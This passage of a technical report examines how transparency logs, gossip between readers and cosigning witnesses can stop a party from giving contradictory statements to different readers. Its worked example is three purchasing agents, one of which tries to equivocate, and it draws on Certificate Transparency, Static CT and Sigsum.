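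Aas reports several incidents in which important logs took longer than the maximum merge delay to add certificates they had promised to include. Lower prices would not have solved this problem. Browser makers can stop trusting a log that misses this deadline, which disrupts everyone who depends on it.

The newer design, called the Static CT API, removes the deadline by changing when the operator answers. The operator briefly collects submissions into a batch, adds the batch to the tree, and only then returns its promises, each of which also contains the entry's position in the log. McPherrin says the merge delay in Sunlight, the first software to implement the design, is zero because the certificate is already in the log when the operator signs.

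Reading also became simpler, because the operator publishes the tree as ordinary files called tiles, each with 256 hashes or 256 entries, and readers assemble their own proofs from them. Any web server or cache can deliver the files, since no database has to compute an answer for each reader. Parts of the design come from the Go checksum database, Google's log of the name, version and hash of modules written in the Go programming language. When a programmer downloads a module, the `go get` command checks an inclusion proof for it.

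McPherrin and Ristić both cite an estimate of about $10,000 a year for a static log run by Filippo Valsorda, who designed the new system. Sunlight handled Let's Encrypt's certificates with a single server handling writes for each log. *The Sunlight CT log implementation and monitoring API* reports that this used about 40 per cent of one processor core, and estimates that one machine could handle 128 times the rate at which authorities were then issuing certificates. According to McPherrin, operators need storage and network bandwidth most. Three purchasing agents would produce perhaps a few thousand short entries a year, so running costs would hardly matter to them.

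Let's Encrypt scheduled its old logs to become read-only on 30 November 2025 and to shut down on 28 February 2026. It later confirmed that the logs for 2026 had become read-only and would remain available only until the end of February.

Browser makers moved more cautiously. In *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*, DeBlasio (2025) announced that Chrome would accept promises from static logs starting in March 2025, provided that at least one promise for each certificate came from an old-style log. Because the software was new, this condition provided a fallback in case several static logs failed at once. In November, DeBlasio (2025) proposed in *Discussion* to drop the condition, since three operators already had approved static logs and many major monitors could read them.

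The condition no longer appears in Google Chrome's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*. A certificate valid for up to 180 days now needs promises from two distinct logs, and one valid for longer needs promises from three. In either case, the logs must belong to at least two operators. Apple still required an old-style promise in April 2026, according to a reply to Valsorda's *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard* (2026). The dashboard showed that Let's Encrypt had begun preferring static logs on 27 March, while other large authorities still used mostly the older logs.

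### How long a speaker waits

With a static log, D has to wait for its entry to join the tree before it receives anything it can show to A. Aas calls the extra wait small but gives no figure. Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* limits the merge delay for static logs to one minute, compared with the conventional 24 hours.

The limit is above zero because a static log could assign a position, answer, and publish the files a little later. Sunlight does not do this, but Chrome wanted to allow software that does. DeBlasio adds that readers who receive the files through a cache may see an entry slightly after the operator publishes it.

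A small log can be faster than Chrome requires. Valsorda's keyserver, a directory of public keys, adds each new key to a transparency log before it confirms the change. It signs a new checkpoint at most once a second and checks every 25 milliseconds whether the checkpoint is finished. It does not batch entries, so the one-second interval delays a user only if another request came just before. These figures are settings, not measured delays, and they exclude network time. Based on them, D would probably wait about a second. That is around 60,000 times the 16 microseconds that a trusted counter needed for a protected message, but it is acceptable for the purchasing agents.

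A log also adds a new way for orders to fail. Ristić describes Certificate Transparency as a bottleneck, because an authority that cannot collect enough promises cannot issue a working certificate. *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (2025) reports that 16 authorities, while switching to new logs, issued certificates that some or all major browsers rejected. Chrome requires logs to be available 99 per cent of the time, which permits an average of about 14 minutes of downtime a day (Acer, *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*, 2025). If D's order counts only after it is logged, a log failure just before the pool closes excludes D even if D is honest. The log's operator could also exclude D deliberately by refusing its entry.

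### Two contradictory entries in one log

An append-only log does not by itself prevent equivocation. D can submit "pool 7: 100 units", which becomes entry 5, and then "pool 7: 0 units", which becomes entry 6. D then sends A the first order and B the second, each with an inclusion proof. Both proofs lead to the same root in the same checkpoint. Although the operator has behaved correctly, A and B are acting on different numbers.

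The same is true of the Go checksum database. If Google logged two different hashes for one version of a module, each would have a valid inclusion proof. Programmers would have to rely on someone reading the log and noticing the second entry. Valsorda calls logs without monitoring "useless". Monitoring takes time, which A does not have if the supplier's offer expires today.

An inclusion proof shows only that an entry is present. To use a log in place of a chip, A also needs to know that no other entry from D counts for the same pool. The agents can ensure this by putting all their orders in a shared log and counting only the first from each speaker, or by giving each speaker its own log, where an entry's position is its number.

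### First entry wins

A shared log can use the first-entry rule of a totally ordered channel. D's order for pool 7 is then the first entry that carries D's signature and names pool 7. In the example, that is entry 5, "100 units".

B cannot apply this rule with an inclusion proof alone, because the proof shows that entry 6 is in the log but not what entries 0 to 5 contain. B therefore has to read all the earlier entries, hash them and rebuild the root, since otherwise the operator could leave entry 5 out of the copy it sends. The answer is then final, because nobody can later insert an entry before number 5 in an append-only log.

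The work is small for three agents, each of which has to read an entry only once, but it grows quickly in a large system. Ristić notes that many certificate logs have more than two billion entries, and even at 10 gigabits per second, a monitor needs a couple of hours to download a whole Sunlight log.

An index could reduce how much of the log readers have to read. The operator would sort entries by speaker and pool into a tree that can prove which entry belongs to "D, pool 7" and that there is no other. But the operator has to update this tree with every new order, and readers then need proof that each new version keeps all the old entries unchanged. A plain consistency proof does not show this, because new items go into the middle of a sorted tree instead of at its end.

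CONIKS, an early system for publishing users' encryption keys, dealt with this by having all users check their own key in every new version. Tomescu, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, in *Transparency Logs via Append-Only Authenticated Dictionaries*, estimated how much data the server would have to send if a service had a billion users and 0.001 per cent of them, or 10,000, changed their key each day. If each change produces a new version and each check takes a proof of 960 bytes, the server has to send about 111 gigabytes every second. They proposed a different data structure that allows efficient proofs that a new version only adds to the old one.

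### One log per speaker

Alternatively, each speaker can have a separate log in which statement k must be at position k. D's order for pool 7 must then be at position 7 of D's log. D can still submit "0 units" after "100 units", but the second order goes to position 8, where it cannot count as an order for pool 7.

Cutter and Hurst, in *Global Consistency for AKD*, propose the same rule for the key directory that WhatsApp uses. The directory's operator regularly publishes a new root hash covering all users' keys. Under the proposal, the operator would put the Nth root at the Nth position of a log, and each user's software could check an inclusion proof for that position. Only one entry can occupy the position, so the software never has to search the log for a competing Nth root.

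If the purchasing agents used a log, D would sign its order and submit it to the operator, who would append it to D's log. D would then send A the order, the operator's latest checkpoint for that log, and an inclusion proof for position 7. A would check both signatures and the proof, without reading any other entries or needing to contact B.

This arrangement satisfies the formal definition of non-equivocation, provided that the log has a single history. Let valid_D(k, m) be true when all of these conditions hold:

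- D's signature on m is valid.
- The operator has signed a checkpoint of D's log whose size N is greater than k.
- An inclusion proof leads from m at position k to the root in that checkpoint.

D's log has a single history if there is one sequence of entries e0, e1, e2 and so on, and every checkpoint the operator signs for the log contains the root of the tree built from the first N entries of that sequence, where N is the checkpoint's size.

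Suppose valid_D(k, m) is true under a checkpoint of size N. In the last step of the inclusion proof, the reader hashed two values and obtained the root. Hashing the hashes of the true tree's two halves also gives the root. Since nobody can find different inputs with the same hash, the reader's two values must be the hashes of those halves. The numbers k and N determine which half contains position k, so the reader's value for that half was correct. The same reasoning applies at each level down to the entry itself, where it gives H(0x00 ‖ m) = H(0x00 ‖ e_k), so m = e_k.

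Suppose that valid_D(k, m′) is also true, perhaps for a different reader a week later, under a checkpoint of another size. The same reasoning gives m′ = e_k. Because the log has a single history, both readers have the same e_k, so m = m′.

The check also meets the practical requirement that every participant can run it and that it always finishes. A needs only D's public key, the operator's public key and the material D sent. Valsorda compares such a bundle to a large signature because a reader can verify it without contacting the log. A can also forward the bundle to B, so it provides transferable authentication.

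D can waste a position by filling it with nonsense. If position 7 contains an order for the wrong pool, the agents' rules can void D's order for pool 7, and everyone who reads position 7 will reach the same conclusion. The operator should accept only entries that D has signed, because otherwise a stranger could use up D's positions.

The log improves on the chip in one respect. If D sends its order to A and nothing to B, B can ask the operator for position 7 instead of asking D. But B must check that the operator's answer is recent. Valsorda's first version of the keyserver lacked this check, so the operator could have hidden new keys from monitors by sending them an old checkpoint. He fixed this by adding a check of the time on signatures from outside witnesses.

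However, separate logs do not establish an order between statements by different speakers. If D's order and the entry that closes the pool are in different logs, the proofs do not show which came first. Madsen's case of the two companies and the opening step stays unsettled for the same reason. A shared log handles both problems. For three agents, reading the whole shared log takes little work, and the common order is probably worth it. Separate logs suit large groups where each reader cares about only a few speakers, and they come closest to what the chip does.

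### Two histories from one operator

The log fails to hold D to one statement if the operator colludes with D and keeps two histories, as an untrusted file server could. The two copies of D's log match at positions 0 to 6, but position 7 contains "100 units" in the first and "0 units" in the second. The operator signs a checkpoint of size 8 for each copy, then sends the first checkpoint to A and the second to B, each with a correct inclusion proof.

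Consistency proofs do not reveal the deception. If A and B both saved the checkpoint of size 7, the operator can prove to each that the new checkpoint extends it, because both copies of the log extend it. But e_7 is now one order for A and another for B, so the last step of the proof no longer follows. A shared log in which the first entry wins has the same weakness.

Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log can get around the auditing mechanisms in their standard by showing different views to different clients, and they conclude that users must treat each log as a trusted third party. The purchasing agents could reduce the risk by adopting Chrome's rule and requiring D's order to appear at position 7 in two logs with different operators. D would then need both operators to lie, since the proof works if either log keeps a single history. But a failure of either log would stop D from ordering.

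With a single operator, D can still deceive A and B as it could with no log, but it now needs the operator as an accomplice, and the operator leaves evidence. That evidence is two checkpoints, both signed by the operator, with the same size but different roots. But A has only one of these checkpoints and B has only the other.

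## Can readers catch a split view by comparing what they were shown?

Two readers can catch a split view by comparing their checkpoints, if those checkpoints come from different histories. Exchanging checkpoints for this purpose is called gossip. It needs no trusted hardware, but it usually exposes the deception only after somebody has acted on it, and it fails if the readers' messages do not get through.

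### What A and B learn from a comparison

In the split view described above, A and B each hold a signed checkpoint of size 8, but with different roots. If A sends its checkpoint to B, B has both. An honest operator signs only one root for each size, so the two checkpoints together prove misconduct to anyone who has the operator's public key.

The operator can make this harder by giving the two readers checkpoints of different sizes. Suppose D adds another entry to B's copy and the operator signs a checkpoint of size 9 for B. B then needs a consistency proof from A's checkpoint to its own. No valid proof exists, because A's history is not the beginning of B's, so the operator sends meaningless hashes or does not answer. *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (Chuat, Szalachowski and colleagues, 2015) points out that neither response is firm evidence.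 Operators do not sign consistency proofs, so B could have made up the bad one, and silence may only be a network fault. In the paper's protocol, B sends an alert, and everyone who receives it checks the problem with the log before passing the alert on.

If B has read all nine entries in its copy, it can get firm evidence without the operator's help. It can compute the root its copy had at size 8 and build the consistency proof from that root to the signed checkpoint of size 9. By signing the size 9 checkpoint, the operator therefore committed to a size 8 root that differs from the one it signed for A. Alternatively, A and B can exchange their inclusion proofs for position 7. A single history has one entry at that position, so valid proofs for both "100" and "0" prove that the operator equivocated, whatever the sizes of the checkpoints.

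A and B could also expose D by exchanging its signed orders directly, but one checkpoint of a shared log covers every statement by every speaker. A reader needs to keep only the latest checkpoint. Chuat and colleagues observe that once the reader has proof that a larger checkpoint extends a smaller one, the larger one reveals any inconsistency the smaller one would, so a comparison next month can still uncover a split made today.

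Checkpoints alone do not show what the operator was hiding. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) used an automated prover to test which culprits each checking method can identify. Gossip identified a log operator that showed two histories, but not a certificate authority that had issued a false certificate, because a checkpoint does not contain the certificate. Similarly, A and B would learn that the operator had deceived one of them, but not which buyer's order differed.

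### How checkpoints travel

Browsers have no standard way to contact each other, and Treitz adds that home routers and firewalls make many of them hard to reach. Chuat and colleagues therefore used websites to pass checkpoints between browsers. A browser attaches its largest checkpoint to its page request, and the site replies with the largest one it has received from other visitors. If the sizes differ, both ask the log for a consistency proof.

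A simulation covered a year of web traffic in 112 countries, with about 2.5 million gossiping browsers (0.1 per cent of users) and 287 participating sites. On average, about 74 per cent of these browsers held a checkpoint less than a day old. Without gossip, the figure was below 22 per cent for browsers that contacted the log only about certificates they had not checked before. With gossip through google.com alone, it was about 67 per cent. However, Google also ran logs, and a go-between is a poor safeguard against a log it runs itself.

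In the simulation, browsers connected to logs to request consistency proofs, which added about 600,000 connections every two hours, equal to 8.58 per cent of their encrypted web connections. When browsers and sites passed the proofs along with the checkpoints, the extra connections fell to about 400 every two hours, or 0.0058 per cent. The simulation measured how quickly recent checkpoints spread, not how often browsers caught an attack, so it supports the method only indirectly.

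*Gossiping in CT* (Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter, 2018) is a draft specification for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. It also uses websites as pools of checkpoints, and adds a way to return suspicious certificates to the sites they name. A browser stores each certificate it receives, along with the logs' promises to include it, and sends them to the same site on later visits. If an impostor gave the browser a false certificate, the real site receives it on a visit after the attack ends. Browsers send this material over a connection they are already using, so an attacker must disrupt ordinary browsing to block it. The draft also lets users send everything directly to an auditor they trust.

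*Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* (Dahlberg, Pulls and colleagues, 2018) proposes a design that requires much less of browsers and websites. When an unencrypted checkpoint passes through a router, the router copies it to a separate computer. That computer later contacts the log anonymously and requests proof that the checkpoint is consistent with the history the computer is shown. The log's operator cannot tell which router the request belongs to, so it does not know which history to present.

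Dahlberg and colleagues traced routes from about 3,500 networks, representing 40 per cent of the older (IPv4) internet addresses. If the 32 top-ranked networks took part, they would cover 31.6 per cent of the sample for checkpoints fetched from Google and 58.1 per cent for those from NORDUnet, a regional operator. Google's figure is lower because fewer networks lie between its servers and users. Routes hardly changed over the 20 days of measurement, so a user whose route avoids the participating networks could remain unprotected for weeks. The design also requires browsers to fetch checkpoints without encryption, even though internet traffic is increasingly encrypted.

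### The odds of catching a split

Suppose a victim compares checkpoints with r peers chosen at random, and a fraction b of all peers collude with the operator. The split stays hidden only if every chosen peer colludes, which happens with probability bʳ. If one third of the peers collude and the victim asks five, the probability is (1/3)⁵ = 1/243, or about 0.4 per cent.

This assumes that every honest peer saw the other history. An honest peer that saw the same false history as the victim cannot reveal the split, so it counts towards b as well. If one third of the peers collude and another third saw the victim's history, b is 2/3, and the probability that five comparisons all miss the split is about 13 per cent. It takes twelve comparisons to bring this below 1 per cent.

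The average number of comparisons until detection is 1/(1 − b), which is 1.5 when b is one third and 3 when b is two thirds. In the second case, a reader that contacts one random peer an hour would need about three hours on average. That is fast enough to limit the damage from a certificate that is valid for months, but too slow if A has to sign a contract within an hour.

A small group has no reason to choose peers at random. A has only two peers, B and D, so a random choice would pick D half the time. If A asks both, it will hear from the honest one as long as the messages arrive.

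### A victim with no honest contacts

The formula fails if an attacker controls all of A's connections. The attacker then decides which peers A can reach, so b is effectively 1 and 1ʳ stays 1 however many peers A asks. Dahlberg and colleagues conclude that no form of gossip after the fact can protect an isolated client.

If A already knows B's public key, the attacker cannot forge B's signature, but it can still block B's messages or replay an old one. An old checkpoint of size 7 would fit both histories, because they differ only from position 7 onwards. A can prevent replay by having B include a fresh random number in what it signs, as readers of the chip's attestations do with the chip. If no answer comes, A must either stop work or carry on without the comparison.

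An attacker who wants to avoid detection altogether must keep the two sides apart permanently, as the untrusted file server must. Chuat and colleagues give the example of a country that deceives all its citizens from behind a national firewall. One person who takes a laptop abroad and visits a participating site could expose the deception.

### Why gossip saw little use

Dahlberg and colleagues (2018) and *Think Global, Act Local* (Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues, 2020) both cite a finding that gossip had "next to no deployment in the wild". Nordberg and colleagues last revised their draft in January 2018, and it has since expired. The IETF working group had aimed only for experimental status, because it wanted more experience with the protocol.

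Privacy was a major obstacle. A log's promise is tied to a particular certificate, so a browser that shows the promise to a third party reveals which site its user visited. Nordberg and colleagues avoided this by having browsers return promises only to the site they came from, but the IETF's *AD Review* found that even this could expose users. If someone received a promise at home and their browser automatically sent it back when they started it at work, the site could link the two locations. The next version of the draft banned sending promises in the background.

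Checkpoints are safer to share because many people hold the same ones. But an operator could give one user a rare checkpoint and recognise that user wherever that checkpoint appeared, so the draft limits gossip to checkpoints from a certain period and excludes logs that issue them too often.

Meiklejohn and colleagues attribute the lack of deployment to the designs' requirements. Some needed significant changes to the internet's infrastructure, and others needed communication among many participants or a blockchain.

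In messaging apps that keep users' encryption keys in a log, the company that runs the log also delivers the messages. Brorsson, Pagnin and colleagues explain in *Consistency-or-Die* that gossip therefore needs a channel the company cannot suppress. Two people can meet and compare codes on their phones, but this does not scale to a billion users.

Apple uses iMessage itself to carry gossip. According to Fasllija in *Split-View Attack Protection for Transparency Systems*, the app puts log hashes in the encrypted part of a small share of messages, and recipients' devices compare them with their own. Fasllija says this detects inconsistencies in real time, but Brorsson and colleagues consider it weak because the hashes don't travel over an independent channel. Their doubt seems justified for the pair of users under attack. If an attacker in control of the service has given Alice a false key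 for Bob, it can decrypt her messages to him and replace the hashes. It would be harder to hide the split from Alice's other contacts, whose keys are genuine.

The danger is not only theoretical. Brorsson and colleagues cite several split views that people have detected in certificate logs.

### What browsers check now

Because of privacy and efficiency concerns, none of the major browsers Treitz examined in 2026 requests inclusion proofs from logs. Chrome is the only one with documented auditing of the logs' promises. Users who opt in send Google a random selection of the certificates and promises they receive, and a Google server checks whether the logs contain the certificates. Firefox and Safari do not do this, and Treitz found no information for Edge or Brave.

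Chrome's method can identify a dishonest certificate authority as well as a dishonest log, because Google receives the certificate itself. But users reveal part of their browsing history to Google and must trust it to act on what it finds.

Treitz gives the chance of detection as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the probability that Chrome audits a certificate and n is the number of false certificates that reach participating users. If p were 1 per cent, an attack with 300 false certificates would have a 95 per cent chance of being detected, but an attack with one would have only a 1 per cent chance. Sampling therefore protects much better against attacks on many people than against an attack on one chosen victim, which is A's situation.

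Without an audit, browser users still have to trust the log operators. Browsers accept promises from seven or eight operators, and an attacker can choose which two to use, so Treitz concludes that all but one of the operators must be honest or at least not collude.

### Are agents better placed than browsers?

Agents that trade with each other avoid most of these obstacles. A, B and D already exchange messages and know each other's public keys. Their orders are meant for the whole group, so sharing them exposes no private browsing. A checkpoint in the format that Meiklejohn and colleagues use takes 112 bytes, and the agents could attach one to every message.

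A dishonest agent can do little to disrupt the comparison. It cannot forge contradictory checkpoints because it lacks the operator's key. If it falsely claims that the operator refused to supply a consistency proof, the other agents can request the proof themselves.

The advantage disappears if one company both runs the log and carries all the agents' messages, because it can block gossip just as a messaging provider can. The advantage is also smaller in a large market, where two agents may receive contradictory statements from D without knowing about each other. An agent that starts afresh for each purchase has no earlier checkpoint to compare with a new one unless its owner stores one.

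An agent with no independent channel to its peers can still test the log. Fasllija describes clients that request a checkpoint twice, once under their own identity and once through an anonymity network such as Tor. If the operator answers every anonymous request from the same history, either A or B will see a mismatch. But the operator may guess who is asking if the anonymous request arrives just after the named one, so A should wait a random time before sending it.

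### Comparing before acting

Gossip after the fact is enough if the parties can undo what they did, as when an authority revokes a false certificate. But A's contract is binding, and B has already bought elsewhere. Proof of the split may help A claim damages or impose a penalty on D, but it does not restore the bulk price.

To avoid the loss, A has to compare checkpoints with B before it signs. A should send B its checkpoint of size 8, with proof that it extends the one B has. B saves it, confirms this to A, and from then on rejects any checkpoint that does not extend it. If B has already seen "0 units", it reports the conflict instead, and neither agent acts. It would not be enough for B to send A its latest checkpoint, because B may not have looked at the log since size 7, and the operator could show B the other history a minute later.

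This prevents the split with one exchange of messages, but it brings back the problem of waiting. A does not know whether B or D is lying, so it needs confirmation from both. D can stop the purchase by not answering, and a failure of B's connection would also stop it.

Meiklejohn and colleagues have a group of outside parties do the comparison instead of the readers. The log operator sends each new checkpoint to these parties, and each party signs it after checking that it extends the last one it stored. Readers then collect signed copies and accept a checkpoint only if they have copies from enough of the parties, so a few can be offline or dishonest.

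Someone must still check the entries after the checkpoint is accepted. Many systems leave this to general auditors, but users cannot verify that the auditors do it. Meiklejohn and colleagues therefore designed a registry called Mog, in which each user's software can audit the full history of that user's entries with much less work than auditing everything.

They timed the exchange of checkpoints in a simulation that delayed every message by 100 milliseconds, as in a worldwide network. Getting a checkpoint accepted took 300 milliseconds in a setting modelled on key directories and 480 milliseconds in one modelled on certificate logs. It took about 3.1 seconds when a quarter of the outside parties were hostile and the others could be offline a tenth of the time. Readers needed another 200 milliseconds to collect the signatures. A would therefore wait between half a second and about three seconds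 longer than with an unchecked log, a small delay for an order of parts.

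## Can outside witnesses stop a split view before anyone relies on it?

Outside witnesses can stop a split view before any reader acts on it if fewer than a third of them help the log's operator cheat and all readers rely on the same witnesses. A witness signs a log's checkpoint only if that checkpoint extends every earlier one the witness signed for that log. Readers reject any checkpoint that has too few of these signatures, which are called cosignatures.

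Readers who gossip must reach each other to compare their views of the log, so an attacker who controls reader A's connections can prevent the comparison. With witnesses, the log's operator collects cosignatures before it publishes a checkpoint. A then checks them with public keys it already has, without contacting anyone. An attacker can still cut A off, but can't make it accept a history that the witnesses refused to sign.

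### Thousands of witnesses in two seconds

*Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) presents CoSi, a system for any authority whose signature many people trust, such as a certificate authority, a time server or a log operator. The authority sends each new statement to its witnesses and publishes it only with their cosignatures. Someone who steals the authority's key must then either also control enough witnesses or show the false statement to honest ones, who may publish it.

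An operator can simply collect separate signatures from its witnesses, but with thousands of them the signatures take up a lot of space and readers spend a long time checking them. CoSi combines them into one. Each witness i has a secret number x_i and a public key X_i = G^{x_i}, where G is a fixed public value and nobody can feasibly work out x_i from X_i. To sign a statement S:

1. Each witness picks a fresh random number v_i and sends the authority V_i = G^{v_i}.
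2. The authority multiplies these values to get V, and sends everyone c = H(V ‖ S), where H is a hash function.
3. Each witness returns r_i = v_i − c·x_i, and the authority adds these up to get r.

The pair (c, r) is the joint signature. A reader multiplies the witnesses' public keys to get X, computes G^r · X^c, and checks that hashing the result with S gives c. The check works because the terms containing the secret keys cancel, leaving V. CoSi arranges the witnesses in a tree to spread the work, and each one combines the values from those below it before passing them up.

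Syta and colleagues tested CoSi with up to 33,825 simulated witnesses on 32 machines, with a 200-millisecond round-trip delay between witnesses. With 8,192 witnesses, a signing round took slightly over two seconds on average and always less than three. Collecting separate signatures was faster in small groups but became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses. The machines were overloaded in the largest tests, so witnesses running on dedicated machines might be faster.

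A joint signature is less than 100 bytes when nearly all the witnesses sign. If many are missing, it must also record who took part, which brings the maximum for 8,192 witnesses to about 1,100 bytes. Adding CoSi to Google's Certificate Transparency software took about 315 lines of code.

The authority has to choose its witnesses, because otherwise an attacker could join under thousands of false names. Anyone can take part in gossip, so Syta and colleagues recommend using it alongside cosigning.

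### One round of the present protocol

There are far fewer than 256 public witnesses today, and they sign separately. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, an open specification, sets out what they must check. Suppose witness W last signed D's log when it had seven entries. D now submits "100 units", which takes position 7 and brings the log to size 8.

1. The operator signs a checkpoint of size 8. It sends this to W with the size of the last checkpoint W signed, which is 7, and a consistency proof between the two.
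2. W checks the operator's signature and confirms that its own record also says 7.
3. W checks that the proof leads from the root it has on record to the new one.
4. W saves the new checkpoint in place of the old one, then returns a cosignature with the current time.
5. The operator publishes the checkpoint once it has enough cosignatures.
6. A accepts D's order if the inclusion proof leads to that checkpoint and enough of the cosignatures are valid.

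Suppose the operator wants to show B a history with "0 units" at position 7. It signs a second checkpoint of size 8 and sends it to W. If the operator again gives 7 as the previous size, W refuses because it has now recorded size 8. If the operator gives 8, W refuses because the two roots differ. The operator could add an entry to B's history and submit a checkpoint of size 9, but it cannot produce a consistency proof from the root W has saved. W therefore never signs B's version.

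W must do the check and save the result in a single step. Otherwise, if it handled two requests at once, it might save the larger checkpoint and then overwrite it with the smaller one. It would then have no record of the entries in between and could sign a different version of them. Restoring W from an old backup would have the same effect, much as restoring an enclave's earlier state lets a trusted chip sign two messages with the same number. A quorum can tolerate a few witnesses that fail in this way, but no other chip can compensate if the one on D's computer fails.

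*Transparency Log Cosignatures* defines W's signature as a statement that, at the stated time, this was the largest consistent version of the log W had seen. It recommends a type of signature that quantum computers could not forge. Each takes 2,420 bytes instead of 64, so eleven would add about 27 kilobytes to the proof that D sends A.

A single cosignature doesn't prove anything about the log's past, because it may be the first that W ever gave. Niels Möller, a developer of the logging system Sigsum, made this point on the project's mailing list in November 2022. Two cosignatures from the same witness show that everything under the smaller checkpoint is also under the larger one. A needs only one cosignature, to confirm that W has recorded D's order and will notice any later attempt to replace it.

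### How many cosignatures are enough?

Let N be the number of witnesses, b the largest number that may be corrupt, and M the number of cosignatures a reader requires. A corrupt witness can sign anything, including two conflicting histories.

To split A from B, the operator needs M cosignatures on each history. The two sets of signers contain 2M names between them, but there are only N witnesses, so at least 2M − N witnesses must be in both sets. Every witness in both sets has signed conflicting histories, and only a corrupt one would do that. The split is therefore impossible if the overlap must contain more than b witnesses:

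2M − N ≥ b + 1.

The log must also keep working if the corrupt witnesses refuse to sign, so the honest ones must be able to supply M cosignatures by themselves:

M ≤ N − b.

Putting the largest permitted M into the first condition gives 2(N − b) − N ≥ b + 1, which simplifies to

N ≥ 3b + 1.

With 15 witnesses, b can be at most four, because five would require 16. When b is four, the first condition requires M to be at least 10, and the second requires it to be at most 11. The table shows what happens with other choices of M. A silent witness may be corrupt or just offline.

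| Cosignatures required, out of 15 | Corrupt witnesses tolerated without a split | Silent witnesses tolerated without a stoppage |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 7 |
| 9 | 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 4 | 5 |
| 11 | 6 | 4 |
| 12 | 8 | 3 |
| 15 | 14 | 0 |

Both 10 and 11 tolerate four corrupt witnesses, whatever those witnesses do. 11 is probably the better choice for the purchasing agents, because a false order could leave them bound by a contract, while a stoppage would usually only delay them.

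A bare majority of witnesses offers less protection than it appears to. Valsorda's demonstration keyserver requires cosignatures from two of three witnesses, which belong to Google's TrustFabric team, the VPN company Mullvad, and Geomys, Valsorda's own organisation, which also runs the keyserver. Here 2M − N = 1, so b must be zero. If Geomys became dishonest, its witness could sign two histories. TrustFabric could sign one in good faith and Mullvad the other, so each history would have two cosignatures. D used the same method to win two different votes when two out of three settled an order.

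CoSi's basic threat model requires only that at least one honest witness has seen each statement, which is enough to expose a forged certificate to public view. If at most f witnesses are corrupt, f + 1 cosignatures guarantee this. With 15 witnesses and f = 4, five cosignatures would be enough, but three separate groups of five could then sign three different histories even if all 15 were honest. Syta and colleagues therefore say that preventing equivocation requires at least 3f + 1 witnesses, of whom 2f + 1 must cosign.

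The one-third limit still applies, but to the witnesses instead of the agents. A and B now need four witnesses, of whom at most one is corrupt. They no longer need a fourth buyer, however many of the other buyers lie. The three buyers could not act as the witnesses themselves, because N = 3 is too small to tolerate even one corrupt witness. If all three had to sign, D could not split A from B, but it could stop every purchase by refusing to sign.

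The change still helps because witnesses are easier to add than trading partners. They don't have to want to buy parts, and A and B can choose organisations with a reputation to lose. Syta and colleagues point out that a group of more than 3,000 witnesses could withstand 1,000 colluding members.

Witnesses do not communicate with each other to settle disagreements, so an operator that tries to cheat may ruin its own log. If it gets seven of the 15 to sign one history and eight to sign the other, neither history can reach 10 cosignatures. The honest witnesses will not sign a history that conflicts with the one they already signed, so the log can't continue. A and B learn that something is wrong before either has acted. The same could happen to an honest operator that restored its log from a backup and then signed different entries in the same positions.

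### How long D waits for cosignatures

Valsorda says that cosigning adds less than one second to each new checkpoint, because the operator contacts all the witnesses in parallel and stops waiting once two have signed. D would therefore wait perhaps two seconds in all for a cosigned proof from a small log. Meiklejohn and colleagues found a similar delay in their simulation, between half a second and three seconds. CoSi took two seconds with 8,192 witnesses, which suggests that a much larger group would not need to be much slower.

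How long a signer waits for a cosigned checkpoint depends greatly on whether the witnesses contact the log or the log's operator contacts them. In Sigsum's first design, which logs signed checksums of software releases and other data, the witnesses asked the log for new checkpoints about once a minute, and the log could take up to five minutes to add an entry. A signer could wait up to five to ten minutes, or as little as one minute, depending on the implementation. Even the longer delay was acceptable for software releases and might be for orders of parts, but Sigsum excluded uses such as issuing certificates instantly. In the newer protocol, the operator contacts the witnesses as soon as it has something to sign.

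### Old checkpoints with valid cosignatures

An operator can mislead B without creating a second history. It gives A the checkpoint of size 8, which includes D's order for 100 units, and keeps giving B the checkpoint of size 7. Both checkpoints have enough valid cosignatures, so B concludes that D has not ordered anything.

Sigsum's *checkpoint timestamp continued* (2021) describes an attack on monitors in which the operator gives a monitor old checkpoints while a victim accepts a newer one that contains a malicious entry. The monitor finds the entry very late or never. Nobody can prove misconduct afterwards, because every checkpoint belongs to the same history.

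The timestamp on each cosignature solves most of this problem. Suppose a quorum signed A's checkpoint at 9:00, and B accepts only a checkpoint that a quorum signed after 9:10. At least one honest witness belongs to both quorums. That witness signed size 8 at 9:00, so it will not sign size 7 later. The operator must either show B the order or fail to produce a recent checkpoint. In the second case, B can't tell whether the operator is dishonest or offline, but it knows not to treat D's order as zero.

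For this to work, the operator has to get fresh cosignatures even when nobody has added an entry. Valsorda's keyserver does so once a day, to limit the load on the witnesses. A purchasing log with a deadline would have to do it every few minutes.

### Who runs the witnesses in 2026?

A witness needs little storage because it keeps only the latest checkpoint of each log. A public Witness Network maintains lists of logs, and participating witnesses download the lists and start signing for any log on them. Valsorda had his keyserver added to the testing list by submitting three lines of configuration.

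Most of the network's witnesses are not yet meant for serious use. Google TrustFabric was still preparing its production witness in April 2026, and said nobody should rely on its development witness, one of the three in Valsorda's policy, for any reason. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns of likely bugs, and the witness's operators get no phone alerts when it fails. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* reports that the company tested its staging witness with 600 requests a second and 50,000 logs, so capacity is unlikely to be the obstacle. The company's production witness was under construction in the second half of 2026, with no launch date.

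Sigsum included its first ready-made policy for production logs and witnesses in version 0.13.0 of its tools. A policy lists the logs and witnesses a reader trusts and sets the number of cosignatures required. According to *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026), this one has three witnesses, run by Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN and Tillitis. The three companies share a parent, which Rudberg acknowledges as a weakness. The formula counts witnesses that fail independently, so these three count as one for a reader worried about pressure on the parent company.

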